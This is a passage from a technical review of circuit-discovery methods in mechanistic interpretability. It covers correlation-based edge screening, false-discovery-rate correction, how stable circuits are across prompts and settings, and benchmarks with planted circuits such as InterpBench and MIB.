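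These proofs apply directly to graphs of feature activations. Patch effects are different because they come from interventions, but the interventions change only one component at a time. In both the perfect chain and the redundant pair, which paired patching couldn't tell apart, each component's patch effect equals the gap on every prompt. The effects therefore have a correlation of 1 whether or not the components are connected. No statistic calculated from these effects can distinguish the two structures, however many prompts are used, but patching the edge between the components can.

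Guo and colleagues nevertheless recommend observational scores for finding candidate features, and correlations between patch effects can likewise be used to find candidate edges. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri rank pairs by these correlations on 50 prompts, then test the highest-ranked pairs by paired patching on 50 others.

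## Do edges proposed by correlation survive paired patching?

In one small experiment by Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, when two components had strongly correlated patch effects, the earlier one usually influenced the later one. The average influence was about three times that in randomly chosen pairs, but most random pairs passed the same significance test. The experiment gives no good evidence that the later component passes this influence on to the model's answer.

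### The experiment

The nodes were again the 120 residual-stream nodes of GPT-2 small, and the prompts were IOI sentences with two kinds of corruption that keep the same name counts. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ranked pairs of nodes on 50 discovery prompts, once by co-influence (plain correlation) and once by partial correlation. They took 50 pairs from the top of each ranking, 50 from the bottom of the co-influence ranking, and 50 at random, then patched them all on 50 other prompts. The new prompts matter because the highest correlations in any sample are partly due to chance.

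The four groups contain at most 200 of the 7,140 possible pairs, or 2.8%. The table gives averages, followed by spreads (standard deviations).

| Group of 50 pairs | Activation influence | Pairs passing the test | Output-level mediation | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top co-influence | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 | 0.068 ± 0.146 |
| Top partial correlation | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 | 0.053 ± 0.178 | −0.213 ± 0.375 |
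| Random | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 | 0.073 ± 0.716 | 0.052 ± 0.303 |
| Bottom co-influence | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 | 0.112 ± 0.454 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri don't give a formula for activation influence (how far patching the earlier node changes the later one), so 0.373 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the other groups' values. If the spreads are across pairs, the gap between the top co-influence pairs and the random pairs is about seven standard errors. Pairs that share a node aren't independent, so this somewhat overstates the certainty, but the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

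The lowest-ranked pairs did about as well as randomly selected ones. A high correlation therefore suggests that a pair is worth testing, but a low one is not a good reason to rule it out.

### Correcting for many tests

The third column counts pairs that passed a significance test corrected for testing many pairs. The test gives each pair a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the pair had no effect. Without the correction, if all 7,140 pairs were tested and none had an effect, about $7{,}140 \times 0.05 = 357$ would still have p-values below 0.05 and pass. The same problem arises in inferring connections between biological neurons. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests 6,320 directed pairs among 80 neurons and calculates that about 316 would pass by chance.

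The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 7,140 pairs, it would accept only p-values below 0.000007 and probably reject many real edges. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false results among the accepted ones instead. For $m$ tests and a limit of $q$, their procedure is:

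1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the $i$-th one $p_{(i)}$.
2. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{m}\,q$.
3. Accept that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Their example has 15 comparisons between two treatments for heart attacks. Nine p-values are below 0.05, but the Bonferroni correction accepts only three results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also accepts a fourth, the comparison of death rates, because its p-value is 0.0095 and its threshold is $\frac{4}{15} \times 0.05 = 0.013$.

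Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri used this procedure with $q = 0.05$. If they applied it to each group separately, all 50 co-influence pairs passed as long as their largest p-value was at most 0.05. On average, at most about 5% of accepted results should be false, which is one or two of the 29 random pairs that passed. Chance therefore doesn't explain why so many random pairs passed.

The original proof assumes independent tests, but tests of pairs that share a node aren't independent. According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the procedure also works when the p-values are positively correlated, and a stricter version covers more general kinds of dependence. The study of biological neurons uses the stricter version, which divides each threshold by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$. This sum is 4.5 for 50 tests and about 9.5 for 7,140.

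### Why most random pairs pass

Most random pairs probably pass because the test checks only whether influence differs from zero. If influence is a distance, it can't be negative, so its average is above zero whenever patching the earlier node changes the later one at all. With enough prompts, a pair will pass even if the change is tiny, as long as it is consistent.

The architecture allows an effect in only 3,630 of the 7,140 pairs. If the 50 random pairs came from all 7,140, about 25 of them could have had any effect, and 29 passed, a difference well within chance. We would expect this result if nearly every pair that could interact passed the test. In that case, we would learn little from a pass beyond the fact that the architecture allows the pair to interact.

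In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) also report that every sparse feature in Pythia-70M has some effect on every feature in a later layer at the same or a later token, but that most of these effects are weak. They therefore look for edges where changing the first feature shifts the second so far that the second feature's values barely overlap with its original ones.

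Pairs that can't interact also make the screening look more effective than it is. If the 21 random pairs that failed had almost no influence, the 29 that passed averaged about $0.122 \times 50 / 29 = 0.21$. The top co-influence pairs would then have 1.8 times the average influence of the random pairs that passed, rather than three times the average of all 50. Part of the apparent gain would come from avoiding impossible pairs, which a researcher can do from the architecture alone.

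A more demanding test compares each edge with random edges instead of with zero. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did this for edges in published circuits. They added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new, presumably irrelevant edges, and measured the change in the score, repeating this 10,000 times for the IOI circuit. In both the IOI circuit and the circuit for completing a date with a later year, they found edges whose removal did not clearly have a larger effect than 90% of these random removals. Removing about 20% of the edges from the first circuit and 50% from the second had little effect on how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour.

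### Are the selected pairs just close together?

Closeness in the network could explain much of the remaining gain. The residual stream at one layer resembles the stream at the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that this similarity increased with model size in several transformers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that later layers also change the stream less. Two nodes at the same token in neighbouring layers should therefore have similar patch effects on every prompt, which would make them highly correlated. Such pairs also have high activation influence whatever the task.

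With ten tokens and 12 layers, there are 110 such neighbouring pairs. They make up only 1.5% of all pairs, so a random sample of 50 would contain about one, but they could fill all of the top 50 places in a correlation ranking. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri don't report where in the network their 50 pairs were. In an earlier trial with ten candidate edges and ten prompt pairs, all ten edges passed, and the top ones were concentrated in the last token's stream at layers 9 to 11. A set of very similar pairs would also produce a small spread, like the 0.059 in the co-influence group.

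A fair comparison would match each selected pair with a random pair separated by the same number of layers and tokens. A simpler baseline would connect each node to the same token's stream one layer later, without using patch effects. If that baseline also scored 0.37, the correlations would not have improved the selection of edges.

### Effects on the model's answer

The selected pairs have the two lowest mediation averages in the table, 0.018 and 0.053, but the differences are small compared with the spread of 0.716 among random pairs. Even the largest gap between groups is only about 1.5 standard errors.

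A low value isn't evidence against an edge either, because this measure (the joint effect minus the later node's effect) is near zero for a perfect chain. It is exactly zero for two nodes in the last token's stream, because patching the later node overwrites everything the earlier one contributed to that stream, and no later token can carry the contribution by another route. If most of the top co-influence pairs are of this kind, their average had to be close to zero.

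The bottom group's results make sense if many of its pairs end in a node that can't affect the answer. The model predicts the next word from the final token's stream after the last layer, so the other nine streams can't affect the answer at that point. Their patch effects are zero on every prompt, so their correlations with other nodes are undefined. Of the 7,140 pairs, 1,035 include at least one of these nodes, and software that records an undefined correlation as zero would put those pairs at the bottom of the ranking.

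Even when the later node in a pair has no effect on the answer, patching the earlier node can change the later node's activation, so the pair can pass the influence test. Its necessity score would be zero, as it is for every pair in the bottom group. Its mediation score would be the earlier node's entire effect on the answer, even though none of that effect goes through the later node. This could be why the bottom group has the highest mediation average. The explanation fits all the numbers for that group, but it is a guess, because Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri don't define necessity or list the pairs.

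The necessity column doesn't clearly support the selected pairs. The average is slightly positive for co-influence and clearly negative for partial correlation. If a negative value means that blocking the later node improves the answer, many partial-correlation edges may lead to nodes that make the answer worse.

The table also leaves out the direct-influence weight, which is the joint effect minus the earlier node's effect. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri describe this weight as their primary target. They planned to compare direct-influence graphs with correlation graphs to find out whether correlation, which takes less compute, was good enough. The experiment doesn't make that comparison, and its best result, on activation influence, requires patching only one node at a time.

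### Edges the ranking may have missed

The experiment can't measure recall, the share of all important edges that the rankings find. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that an intervention score is an average over a particular population of tests. Here, a pass rate of 50 out of 50 applies only to pairs at the top of one ranking, not to the thousands of pairs below them.

The random group suggests that the ranking missed some strong edges. If influence can't be negative, 50 values with an average of 0.122 and a spread of 0.253 must include at least one of about 0.63 or higher. At least one random pair therefore had far more influence than the average top co-influence pair. That pair might also be in the top 50, but a random sample of 50 would include fewer than one of those pairs on average.

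Other studies also check mainly the edges that score highest. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares gradient-based edge weights with direct intervention results in 300 conversations. The two agree substantially, but the test covers only the 40 highest-weighted edges between layers in each graph, so it would miss important edges with low weights.

Solinsky and Pakhomov searched for features that make Pythia-70M use a plural verb by testing the 60 candidates with the largest gradients. On sentences such as "The man that the dog", this search missed two of three plural-noun features they had identified on simpler sentences. When they later changed those two features directly, both strongly affected the verb.

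Activation influence takes one pass per node, so a researcher could measure it for every pair instead of relying on a ranking. On the 50 test prompts, that takes 6,000 forward passes, while patching 200 pairs jointly takes 10,000. With the full set of scores, the researcher could check how many of the strongest pairs each ranking found, and whether the rankings still helped among pairs at the same distance. Screening is more useful for joint effects, because measuring them for all pairs on the same prompts would take 357,000 passes.

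Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also don't report how many pairs appear in both top groups. If the groups contain mostly the same pairs, the second result adds little to the first, but if they differ, combining them might find more edges. Partial correlation was at a disadvantage because 50 discovery prompts are too few to estimate it reliably for 120 nodes.

### Classifying graphs by prompt type

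Most of Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's other results come from their classifier of prompt types, which they tried with several descriptions of each graph. One description, subtree features, counts local patterns, such as a node at a certain layer and token together with its neighbours. Another, signed edges, records whether each possible edge is present and whether its weight is positive or negative.

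The table gives the share of graphs classified correctly. Guessing would get half right. In the first comparison, one corruption replaces a single name and the other swaps both names. In the second, both corruptions contain each name equally often.

| Information given to the classifier | Different name counts | Matched name counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text only | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| Raw patch effects | 1.000 | 1.000 |
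| Co-influence graph, subtree features | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Partial-correlation graph, subtree features | 0.552 | 0.917 |
| Co-influence graph, signed edges | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Partial-correlation graph, signed edges | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Co-influence graph, edges shuffled | 0.505 | 0.500 |

The gap between 0.912 and 0.552 almost disappears with signed edges. It mainly reflects different local patterns in the two kinds of graph, rather than co-influence producing better graphs. In the first comparison, a classifier could get every answer right by counting the names in the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a classifier as evidence about a model's internals only if it beats one trained on the prompt text. By that standard, only the second comparison counts, and there the raw patch effects are enough without a graph.

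Harder tests gave a similar result. With four kinds of prompt, where chance accuracy is 0.25, signed edges reached 0.750 and raw patch effects 0.758. When the four kinds came from three different tasks, signed edges reached 0.729, slightly below the 0.763 from the prompt text alone.

Shuffling the edges reduces accuracy to chance, so the classifier does use their positions. But the positions only need to differ consistently between the two kinds of prompt. If someone relabelled the edges the same way in every graph, so that an edge from layer 2 to layer 5 always appeared as one from layer 7 to layer 9, a classifier based on signed edges would be just as accurate, although every edge would be wrong. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that being able to read a property from activations is only correlational evidence about how the model computes.

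## Do different methods, settings and samples return the same edges?

Two searches for the circuit behind one behaviour usually return only some of the same edges. They agree on far more edges than chance would produce, but some reasonable choices of settings lead to circuits with almost nothing in common.

How much these differences between circuits matter depends on their cause. Random variation in the sampled prompts can put an edge above the cut-off in one search and below it in the next, and using more prompts reduces this noise. Changing the corruption, output score or type of prompt changes what the search measures, so two different circuits can both be correct. A network can also contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour equally well, so more than one can be correct even with unlimited data and fixed settings. This happened in the tiny OR network, where ACDC kept whichever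 edge it tested second.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers usually compare circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two circuits have ten edges each and share eight, they contain 12 different edges in total, so their overlap score is 8/12, or 0.67, even though each circuit shares 80% of its edges with the other. Circuits of equal size must share 89% of their edges to score 0.8.

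Two circuits of $k$ edges picked at random from a graph of $|E|$ edges share about $k^2/|E|$ of them, which gives an expected overlap of roughly

$$\frac{k}{2|E| - k}.$$

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so two random circuits of 200 edges each would have an expected Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.003. For two circuits of 10,000 edges each, it would be 0.18. Two small circuits can therefore overlap many times more than expected by chance and still share few edges.

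Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap score. A ten-edge circuit that lies inside a 200-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.05 with it. Senthil Kumar therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one includes. Across random seeds, his circuits for four tasks had median overlaps of 0.53 to 0.83, or 45 to 243 times the chance level. Their containment was 0.89 to 0.95, so they differed mostly in how many edges were kept.

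### How much one edge's score varies

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time, on indirect object identification (IOI) and on completing a date with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

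A circuit can be reliable even if its edge scores vary between prompts, because researchers average over many prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation is one and a half times the mean, the standard error is 15%. But a search that keeps the top 200 edges can still return a different circuit when scores near the cut-off are close. If the 200th and 201st edges differ in score by 2%, an error of 5% can easily swap them.

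### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by drawing prompts from the original at random with replacement. On average, each new dataset contained about 63% of the original prompts. They then searched for a circuit on each one with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages slopes between the two prompts. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean overlap between pairs of circuits.

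| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
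| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of the eight combinations meets this threshold, and it returned the same circuit every time. Excluding that combination lowers the average bootstrap overlap to 0.50.

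Resampling old prompts changed the circuit more than generating new ones, which is odd. The bootstrap circuits also matched the full model much less well. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling loses about a third of the distinct prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so something else probably differed between the experiments. Some of the low overlaps are between circuits that didn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

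Better methods can reduce this noise. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the slope at every step between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. On samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, their scores gave overlaps about as high as EAP-IG's or higher, with similar faithfulness. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines results from 1,000 random deletion masks per run and reports a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds. This shows that a search can be repeatable across masks, but not that its results are stable on new images.

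### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of edge attribution on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which differed in the gradient estimate, the way scores combine across prompts, and the values that replace removed edges. They compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on the later-year task.

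These circuits have only 3 to 33 edges. The overlap of 0.071 is between a nine-edge and a six-edge circuit that share one edge. The overlap of 0.086 is between a ten-edge and a 28-edge circuit that share three, and it would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one. The outputs of all seven IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. The result is a good reason not to report such small circuits, but it is weak evidence about how much the edges vary among circuits that match the full model.

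The edges in larger circuits vary within a limited set. In GPT-2 small, 330 circuits for the later-year task, found with many combinations of settings, together contained only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most common, from MLP 10 to the output, appeared in 92%.

Mahale explored the settings more systematically on IOI in GPT-2 small. He crossed seven choices, taking every option from published software:

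- the objective used to score edges
- the values that replace removed edges
- the corrupted prompts
- the metric used to evaluate the circuit
- the threshold for accepting it
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

He preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan before the main run. One objective crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the other 8,279 did not.

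The mean overlap between these circuits was 0.14 and the median was 0.04. Two circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would overlap by about 0.003 by chance. Differences in circuit size explain most of the low median. A third of the circuits have ten edges and more than a quarter have 10,000, so the overlap between one of each can't exceed 0.001. Given the number of circuits at each size, the median could be at most 0.05 and the mean at most about 0.29, even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one.

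The mean is therefore about half the maximum that the sizes allow, so much of the disagreement is not due to differences in size. Only pairs of equal size, about a fifth of the total, could exceed 0.8, because the sizes in every other pair differ by at least a factor of two. About 1% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, or roughly one in twenty of the equal-sized pairs.

### Which choices matter most

The combination of replacement values and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the size of Mahale's circuits, while the metric accounted for 0.7%.

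The metric mattered more for what a reader would conclude. Mahale summarised each circuit in a short standard statement of its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements for two circuits differed 73.2% of the time. Fixing the metric reduced this to 59.4%, the largest effect of any single choice. Fixing the seed reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

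Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.5%, while random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 42.3% of the time. When the statement mentioned only the layers, 27.1% of equal-sized pairs still disagreed. The edges therefore carry information about the model, but two competent analysts could report different locations for the same behaviour.

The seed hardly mattered, so Mahale's results mostly show the effect of changing the criterion for judging a circuit. Sufficiency, for example, requires that the circuit preserve the behaviour on its own, while comprehensiveness requires that removing the circuit destroy the behaviour. The sufficiency test rejected 78% of circuits and the comprehensiveness test almost none, so over half of the final set came from comprehensiveness. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version on Pythia-160m but had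 not run it by August 2026.

When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuit they found in GPT-2 small also changed with the strength of the noise. A component may matter when the noise alters the input slightly but not when it makes the input unrecognisable.

### Prompts with a different form

Rewording a prompt can also change how the model handles it. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Adding more prompts from both groups would only give a more precise average of two different circuits.

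In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found similar clusters on IOI by tracing what makes each attention head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads that appeared in several clusters could receive different signals in each, so circuits with a high overlap can still differ in what they compute.

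A low overlap is also inconclusive, so in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether each circuit still worked on other versions of its task. They compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models.

| Does each circuit work on the other version? | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
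| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap barely predicts whether a circuit transfers. Transfer failed most clearly when the position of the relevant item changed. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a box, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues also combined prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling objects in boxes, and found a single circuit for the mixture that was faithful to both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

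Sun avoids the cut-off by comparing the full ranking of edge scores. He split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. In Gemma-2 2B, the subtasks fell into about five families, each with similar rankings. Sums with a longer first number belonged to a different family from sums with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers also sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, so the difference between graphs here corresponds to a difference in behaviour.

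### Can different circuits do the same computation?

Conversely, two circuits can look different but work alike. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. They had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control set. For each model and word set, they ran ACDC three times, using new sequences each time, and obtained 75 circuits in total.

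In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the mean overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and 0.385 between circuits from the same band, so the band made little difference. Only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs for a band. Across the five models, circuits were still 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on data from another run as on their own data.

Edges found for only one band were also useful for the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all bands, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Except in the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests that the bands share a core of edges and that the remaining edges can substitute for one another. EAP-IG ranked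 most of the band-specific edges too low to be included in a circuit of that size, as one would expect if small fluctuations decided which ones ACDC kept.

EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size agreed no better, with overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. But many of the disagreements involved a circuit that didn't work, because in the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits of that size recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy.

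These tests could have missed real specialisation, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that using the table depended on MLP layers. Circuits had an overlap of 0.789 within the same rule and 0.211 between different rules. They didn't transfer from one rule to the other.

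This control shows that the tests can detect mechanisms that give different answers, but not that they can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer, because a circuit using either would pass the transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between frequency bands in the full model. The output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. This is good evidence that the model represents the bands alike, but the swaps don't compare the computations inside the extracted circuits.

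The results also depend on how strictly a circuit is tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* removes every edge outside the circuit, while many earlier studies used a looser test that kept all outgoing edges of any component in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as edges but tested it by ablating whole components. In the Pythia models, the looser test raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, which can make incomplete circuits look equally good.

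### Do the circuits agree on individual prompts?

Mahale replies that his circuits are not interchangeable. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. To separate this from chance, he used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Here $p_e$ is about 0.597, so kappa is only 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

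For the smallest circuits, this is weak evidence of different mechanisms. They were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two names, and circuits that can't do the task don't have a mechanism for it that they could share. The largest circuits were right up to 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few errors. Zhang (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that circuits often reproduce a model's correct answers but miss most of its errors. An IOI circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors, and restoring some omitted heads raised this to 75.1% with almost no loss on correct answers. Two circuits could therefore share the main mechanism but fail on different prompts because they leave out different minor components.

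The agreement figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues have the same weakness. Their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples in the four larger models. These circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time on average, and two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither set of figures shows whether successful circuits reach the answer in the same way.

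We can be certain that more than one circuit fits a network only when the network is small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed every possible circuit and found many that reproduced the network's output without error. Sampling noise can't explain this, because they checked every circuit and kept the question the same.

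The copying experiments are the best evidence from larger models that many different sets of edges can work equally well. They don't establish that the model contains several independent routes to the answer, because the circuits share a core and ACDC's choices are noisy. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that testing whether the routes are independent would take targeted ablations of several circuits. If they are, the behaviour should survive the removal of any one route but not the removal of all of them.

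## How can a graph be checked when the true one is unknown?

Agreement between two searches doesn't show that either graph is right, because both can make the same mistake. Two numbers describe how accurate a graph is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{real edges in the graph}}{\text{all edges in the graph}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real edges in the graph}}{\text{all real edges}}.$$

A graph with 50 edges, 45 of them real, has a precision of 90%. If the network has 90 real edges, the graph's recall is 50%.

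Nobody has a list of the real edges in a trained language model, so researchers use substitutes. They can run a method on an artificial network in which they planted the circuit. They can remove everything outside a circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. They can also test a random sample of edges one by one, including edges the method rejected. Only the random sample gives an estimate of precision and recall for the model they want to understand.

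### Networks with planted circuits

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled network needs one MLP layer, which marks each x, and one head in the next layer, which averages the marks. The other parts are idle, so the true edges can be read from the program.

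Even here, the list of real edges depends on the type of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that the head also reads token positions directly from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching that edge from another prompt changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had scored patching-based methods against the list of edges needed under zero ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When scored against the list of edges needed under patching, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

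Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component and combined three kinds of training:

1. Run the program and the transformer on one input. Replace the value of one program step with its value on a second input, and do the same to the matching component. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
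2. Replace the activation of a component that has no assigned step, and penalise any departure from the correct output.
3. Train on ordinary inputs with nothing replaced.

Without the second kind of training, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. The collection has 86 models, each carrying out one small algorithm. One follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

The planted edges are less certain than the planted components, because the training replaces whole components, not individual connections. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that keeping only the listed edges could leave out contributions the circuit needs, so they kept every outgoing edge of each planted component.

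### Exact patching scored below chance

For their 2025 benchmark, MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained another network with a simplified IOI circuit. They evaluated methods on it by edge AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen real edge higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the real edges score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the false ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. The real edge has the higher score in 8 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

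| Method | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating input embeddings | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 |

Random scores should average 0.5, so the 0.44 gives some idea of how far luck can move a result on a single network.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests each edge alone. Neither reason fully explains an AUROC as low as 0.28. Fewer examples make the edge scores noisier, which should move the AUROC towards 0.5. When edges are tested alone, an edge with a working substitute scores about zero, which puts it level with irrelevant edges but not below them.

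The sign of the effects could explain a result well below 0.5, though this is a guess. If many real edges lower the output score and the ranking keeps the sign, those edges rank below edges that do nothing.

Other evidence suggests that intervening on edges isn't itself the problem. ACDC also patches edges, but it keeps earlier removals in place while testing the next edge. On 16 InterpBench models, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no significant difference between them, while plain EAP did poorly. Exact edge patching correctly measures the effect of one intervention, but that effect isn't enough to determine whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

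A method can also have a high AUROC but very low precision. Suppose 100 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small are real, and each one ranks above exactly 81% of the false edges. The AUROC is 0.81, but about 6,150 false edges rank above every real one, so a graph of the top 100 edges would contain no real edges.

One way to avoid this problem is to count errors directly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) did so on 16 InterpBench models and found that missed edges made up about 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for the paper's own method. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 real edges per model.

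Recall may be lower still in real language models, because compiled programs contain few interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked the 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository and found no interaction between any component and its bypass in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of most patches add together. A method that ignores interactions is no less accurate on such programs. This finding covers only the compiled programs, and the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them could still contain interactions.

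### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

A faithfulness test can use the language model itself. MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $\mathcal{N}$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated. The result is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the model. Because it depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With $\mathcal{C}_k$ for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, they compute two areas:

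$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk.$$

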